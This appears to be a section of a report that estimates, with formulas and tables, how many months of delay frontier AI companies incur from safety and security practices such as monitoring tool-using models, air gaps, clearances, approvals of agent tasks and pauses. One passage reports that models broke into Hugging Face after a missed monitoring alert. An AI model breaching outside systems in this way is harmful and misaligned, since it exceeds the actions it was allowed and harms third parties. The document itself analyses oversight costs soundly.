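A company can reduce the risk of preparing for the wrong threat by starting with measures that work against several. For example, blocking outgoing traffic by default makes it harder for a thief to steal the weights and for a model to attack an outside website. A detector trained to recognise one kind of attack is more likely to become obsolete, but engineers can replace it quickly. Buildings are useful against many threats but hard to change once construction begins, so companies could reserve land, power and space for separate networks first and choose the specific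 equipment later.

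## Turning the costs into months of delay

Computing overhead, lost staff time and pauses delay development in different ways, so an evaluator has to convert each into months separately. A constant computing overhead puts a company a fixed number of days behind, while lost staff productivity puts it further behind every month, at least for the first year or two. A pause on the critical path delays development by about as long as the pause lasts. For the invented company below, these conversions give a first-year delay of about three weeks under a light package of practices and four to five months under a strict one.

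### Computing overhead

A company that needs 10% more computing power for the same research is delayed only by the time it takes to add that much, rather than falling 10% behind. The delay is short because AI companies are adding chips quickly.

Suppose the computing power a company has for research grows by a factor g each year. A practice applies to a share a of the research work and adds an overhead h to that share, so the same work now needs 1 + ah times as much computing. Growth makes up the difference after L years, where

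g^L = 1 + ah, and therefore L = ln(1 + ah) ÷ ln(g)

OpenAI's monitoring has an overhead of about 20% (h = 0.2). If it covers half of the research work (a = 0.5) and the company's computing power quadruples each year (g = 4), the lag is ln(1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ÷ ln(4) = 0.069 years, or about 25 days. A year later the company is still 25 days behind, because its computing power quadruples with or without the monitoring.

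Recent figures support a g of about 4. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and expects similar growth for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put yearly growth in computing spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Computing power normally grows faster than spending because a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

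The leading companies' computing power may not keep growing this fast. They have been taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, and once they have most of them, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production allows. The computing power of all AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the 25-day lag would become 38 days. The lag would also be longer if a company used more of its new chips to serve customers, because g measures only the growth of research computing.

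The share a is harder to find because OpenAI doesn't publish it. Some of the overhead may also not displace any other work. Denain and Wu observe that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final training runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix faults. Monitoring that can wait an hour could run while those chips are idle.

The lag stays constant only as long as the monitoring overhead does. If the company doubled that overhead to 40%, the lag would rise to 48 days.

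### Lost staff productivity

A researcher who loses a fifth of the week to approvals and file transfers does less research this month and again next month. Overall progress slows by less than a fifth, because it also depends on computing power. A common way to model this is

speed of progress = (staff productivity)^b

where b, the labour exponent, is a number between 0 and 1. If staff lose a share x of their productivity, progress slows by 1 − (1 − x)^b. With b at 0.4, a 20% loss makes progress 8.5% slower, so after a year the company is about a month behind.

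Redwood Research gives the fullest derivation of an exponent of this size. It estimates that the speed of AI research varies with staff productivity to the power 0.55 and with computing power to the power 0.45. It also attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Faster staff directly speed up only the algorithmic part, so the overall exponent is 0.55 times two thirds, or about 0.37. Redwood Research considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible for the staff productivity exponent, which makes the overall exponent roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

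Other estimates are of how much progress would speed up if staff worked faster by a given factor. Dividing the logarithm of the progress speedup by the logarithm of the staff speedup converts each estimate into an exponent. One estimate comes from AI Lab Watch, a site that assesses AI companies' safety practices, and another from Redwood Research's interpretation of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

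| Estimate | Staff speed-up | Speed-up in progress | Exponent b | Yearly delay from a 20% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research interprets it | 40 times | 2 times | 0.19 | 0.5 months |
| AI Futures Project | 8 times | 2 times | 0.33 | 0.9 months |
| Redwood Research | 5.3 times | 2 times | 0.42 | 1.1 months |
| AI Lab Watch | 10 times | 3 times | 0.48 | 1.2 months |
| Kwa | 3.5 times | 2 times | 0.55 | 1.4 months |

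The estimates are not independent, because Kwa uses Redwood Research's exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. The two figures differ because Kwa counts only research, not the contribution of larger training runs. An earlier model of Kwa's, published as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), gives labour a much smaller share of research input, between 12% and 35%. With the same adjustment for training runs, the exponent is roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and a 20% loss delays progress by one to two weeks a year. Kwa describes these values as educated guesses.

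At the extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on the computing power available for experiments. The exponent is then zero, and lost staff time causes no delay. The paper makes this assumption partly to simplify the mathematics.

The exponent suits a loss that slows everyone equally. Redwood Research argues that hiring more people helps much less than making the same people faster, so losing a tenth of the staff should delay progress less than slowing everyone by a tenth. A rule that excludes some researchers may therefore cause less delay than the formula gives, unless it excludes the best ones.

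The formula also overstates the delay over several years, so it is a reasonable guide for the first year but an upper limit after that. In METR's model, new ideas get harder to find, and growing computing power keeps research moving. With Redwood Research's exponents, computing power growing fourfold a year and a constant number of staff, a permanent 20% loss puts algorithmic research 1.1 months behind after one year, 1.7 after two and 2.0 after three. The lag never exceeds about 2.4 months, because growing computing power gradually makes up for the missing work, as it does for a computing overhead.

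### What company data show about staff and chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace staff with computing power. They collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys many more chips per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages, chips are probably a good substitute for staff.

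The first version of their model gave this result, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. This means that a 1% rise in wages relative to chip prices went with a 2.58% rise in computing power per employee. The second version counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing power. The elasticity was then about zero, which means a company needs staff and large experiments in fixed proportions.

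The two results imply very different delays from the same security rule. If chips can replace staff, a company can avoid much of the delay by buying more chips. If the two are needed in fixed proportions, the scarcer one limits progress. Losing 20% of staff time would then slow a company short of people by the full 20%, but might not slow a company short of chips at all.

The data cannot settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. They acknowledge that both results could be wrong if that ratio changed much. A company can learn more by checking whether its experiments usually wait for chips or its chips sit idle until researchers launch experiments. A small loss of staff time will do little harm in the first case but a lot in the second.

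### Pauses

A pause delays the next model by

delay = P − s

where P is the length of the pause and s is the slack, the time the paused step could have slipped without holding anything up. On the critical path, s is zero. OpenAI's two-week training pause seems to have had little slack, since Fortune (2026) quotes the explanation that Astra was late "because everything was paused".

A company can later make up some of the time lost to a pause because new chips keep arriving. If its computing power grows fourfold a year, it has about 5% more after a two-week pause than before. If it can use all of that power, a ten-week training run then takes about nine and a half weeks. But the delay can be longer than the pause if the company loses reserved hardware or if staff need time to restart what they stopped.

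### A light package and a strict one

A hypothetical company has 1,000 researchers, computing power that grows fourfold a year, and its own frontier model to write code. It is choosing between two packages of safety and security practices.

Under the light package, the developer caps the data leaving its network, vets new staff privately and requires two-person approval for model weights and critical code. It monitors a quarter of its research computing at an overhead of 20%. Outside testers start work before training ends. Staff lose about 2% of their productivity, and putting all the measures in place delays the critical path by a week.

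Under the strict package, the company puts all research behind an air gap, with its own models inside. New researchers wait for government clearances, and strict compartments separate the teams. Monitoring covers three quarters of research computing at an overhead of 30%. File transfers take 5% of staff time, compartments 10%, the wait for clearances 10% and other approvals 2%. Together these leave 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.98, or 75%, of the staff's original productivity. The company prepares for the switch-over while other work continues, but the switch still stops work on the critical path for a month and a half.

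The total delay in months after the first year is

12 × ln(1 + ah) ÷ ln(g) + 12 × [1 − (1 − x)^b] + P

with P in months and no slack. The table uses 0.4 for b, with a range from 0.2 to 0.5.

| Source of delay in the first year | Light package | Strict package |
|---|---|---|
| Computing overhead | 0.4 months (0.1 to 1.2) | 1.8 months (0.8 to 2.9) |
| Lost staff productivity | 0.1 months (0.0 to 0.3) | 1.3 months (0.3 to 3.5) |
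| Set-up and pauses | 0.2 months (0 to 0.7) | 1.5 months (0.5 to 6.0) |
| Total | 0.7 months (0.1 to 2.2) | 4.6 months (1.6 to 12.4) |

The ranges for computing assume that ah is between 0.01 and 0.15 in the light package and between 0.1 and 0.4 in the strict one. Losses in staff productivity range from 1% to 5% in the light package and from 10% to 50% in the strict one. The 50% figure matches the South Korean fintech association's claim that productivity fell by half. Even if that claim were true of an AI company, its progress would slow by about 24%, not 50%, with b at 0.4.

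The ends of the total ranges are unlikely because they require every input to be at its best or worst at the same time. If the errors are independent, a more realistic range is about 0.3 to 1.7 months for the light package and 3 to 10 months for the strict one.

Most of the delay comes in the first year. In the second, the computing lag does not grow and the set-up is over, so only lost productivity adds to the delay, by at most 1.3 months under the strict package and about three days under the light one.

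### The inputs that matter most

The next table changes one input of the strict package at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input | Range | Total first-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stop on the critical path | 0.5 to 6 months | 3.6 to 9.1 months |
| Staff productivity lost | 10% to 50% | 3.8 to 6.2 months |
| Computing overhead across all research (ah) | 10% to 40% | 3.6 to 5.7 months |
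| Yearly growth in computing power (g) | 5 down to 2.5 | 4.3 to 5.5 months |
| Labour exponent (b) | 0.2 to 0.5 | 3.9 to 4.9 months |

How long the company has to stop development affects the total delay more than anything else. The strict package assumes that the company can prepare in advance. If it instead had to halt development until it had built protection against the most capable states, which might take two years, the pause would be several times as long as all the other delays put together.

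The labour exponent matters least over one year, even though experts disagree widely about it. An evaluator with limited time should therefore examine the plan for the switch-over before the economic models. For the light package, the most useful number is the share of research computing that the company monitors, because computing overhead causes more than half of the delay.

### When AI agents do much of the research

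The calculation changes as AI agents take over more of the work, because the remaining human steps then limit how fast the work goes. In METR's model, automating a share f of research tasks makes research staff 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as productive, so automating half of the tasks doubles their productivity and automating 90% multiplies it by ten.

Now suppose a person must approve every task, and each approval takes 5% of the time the task would have taken a person to do. Without agents, approvals add 5% to the staff's work. If agents do 90% of the tasks, the staff's own work has shrunk to a tenth of what it was, but they still have just as many approvals to give. In general,

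extra staff time = q ÷ (1 − f)

where q is the time an approval takes as a share of the time a person would need for the task.

| Tasks that agents do | Extra staff time | Slower progress (b = 0.4) | First-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1.9% | 0.2 months |
| 50% | 10% | 3.7% | 0.4 months |
| 75% | 20% | 7.0% | 0.8 months |
| 90% | 50% | 15.0% | 1.8 months |

The same rule therefore causes about eight times as much delay. METR's model put f between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Kwa later estimated that Anthropic's researchers had become about 2.8 times as productive, which would correspond to an f of 64%. In October, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

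This model may underestimate how well staff can work around bottlenecks. Kwa points out that if coding had taken half of researchers' time and the rest of their work had been a strict bottleneck, Anthropic's code output could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. Some of the extra code may have been of little use, but researchers evidently found ways to use their faster tools. A mandatory approval is harder to work around than an ordinary bottleneck, so the table is probably more accurate for approvals than for other work.

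If automated checks handle the routine cases and people approve only one task in ten, the delay at 90% automation falls from 1.8 months to about a week.

A network rule that shuts agents out altogether would delay development much more. If agents do half of the tasks, the rule halves staff productivity and delays development by nearly three months in the first year. If they do three quarters, the delay is about five months.

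Greater use of agents also raises a, the share of research computing that needs monitoring. With h at 0.2 and g at 4, raising a from a quarter to three quarters increases the lag from 13 days to 37. Better agents also speed up the research that produces the next AI model, so a delay to one model further delays the ones after it. Delays from lost productivity may therefore keep growing for longer than they do in METR's model with a constant number of staff.

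### Mistakes that distort the total

People often add up delays that happen at the same time, which overstates the total. OpenAI's two-week training pause overlapped with the hold on its largest run, so that run was at most 40 days late, not 54. Similarly, if one security rule makes a researcher wait two days for a file and another requires a three-day wait for an approval, the total wait is three days, not five, as long as both requests can go in together.

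The average overhead of a safety or security practice is a poor estimate of how much computing a developer would use or save by doing slightly more or less of it. Suppose monitoring adds 5% to the computing used by ordinary work and 80% to that used by cybersecurity tests. If the tests make up a fifth of the computing being monitored, the average overhead is 20%. Extending monitoring to another ordinary project would add only 5% to that project's computing. Removing it from all ordinary work, which makes up the other four fifths, would save only a fifth of the computing used for monitoring. The overhead at OpenAI also varies between workloads, so the company's average is a poor estimate for any one of them.

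A company needs to know the net delay from a safety or security practice, which is the time the practice takes minus the time it saves by preventing setbacks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings, including an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June, two weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. Acting on that alert might have prevented weeks of disruption.

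Suppose the light package cuts the yearly chance of a six-week stoppage from 30% to 10%, which saves an average of about eight days a year. In the first year the package adds about 23 days of delay, so the company loses about 15 days overall. In the second year it adds at most three days, so the company gains at least five. These probabilities are invented, and a real company would have to estimate them from its own incidents and near misses.

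Some evidence, such as the study of US pathogen laws, cannot go into these formulas at all because it measures expense and not time.

### The practices ranked by cost in speed

The table ranks practices by how much they would probably delay the invented company in their first year. The ranking doesn't account for how much protection each practice provides, so some near the top may still be worth the delay, and some near the bottom may protect very little.

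The evidence grade applies to the resources a practice uses, such as hours or computing power. Delays calculated from lost staff time also depend on the labour exponent, so the evidence for them is never better than expert judgement. The table assumes that compartments reduce staff productivity by between 5% and 20%. For clearances, the lower figure covers only the waiting time, and the higher one assumes that 40% of researchers have to leave because they are not citizens.

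| Practice | Likely first-year delay | Evidence grade | What makes it cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping development until protection against the most capable states is ready | Months to years | Expert judgement | Building facilities and hardware in advance |
| Isolation that shuts AI agents out of research | 3 to 5 months | Expert judgement | Running the company's own agents inside |
| Government clearances for all researchers | 0.5 to 2 months | Engineering estimate | Requiring them only for people who can copy or expose the weights |
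| Air gap around all research, with AI agents inside | 0.5 to 2 months | Expert judgement | Internal copies of software, fast file approval, early experiments left outside |
| Human approval of every agent task | 0.4 to 1.8 months | Expert judgement | Sandboxes, automated checks, approval by type of action |
| Emergency pause to add missing safeguards | 0.5 to 1.4 months each time | Engineering estimate | Acting on early warnings, restarting work in order of importance |
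| Monitoring of models that use tools | 0.4 to 1.2 months, without growing | Engineering estimate | Cheap detectors that pass on less work, use of idle chips |
| Strict compartments between research teams | 0.2 to 1 month | Expert judgement | Boundaries that follow existing teams, a few people who can see across them |
| Encrypted computation, for jobs on a single chip | Up to 9 days, without growing | Measured | Newer chips, which large training runs need in any case |
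| Watching staff for signs of theft | 1 to 7 days | Measured, except for false alarms | Unlocking accounts within hours |
| Ten-day wait before staff use a new model | 1 to 3 days per model | Engineering estimate | Checks that run in parallel and start on earlier checkpoints |
| Two-person approval for weights and critical code | Up to 2 days | Measured | Small changes, reminders to reviewers |
| Testing before public release | Close to none, if staff can use the model meanwhile | Engineering estimate | Outside testers who start before training ends |
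| Egress limits | Close to none | Engineering estimate | Keeping large analyses inside the network |
| Filters for dangerous requests | Close to none | Measured | Probes that reuse the model's own calculations |
| Staged public release | Close to none | Engineering estimate | Early access for the company's own researchers |
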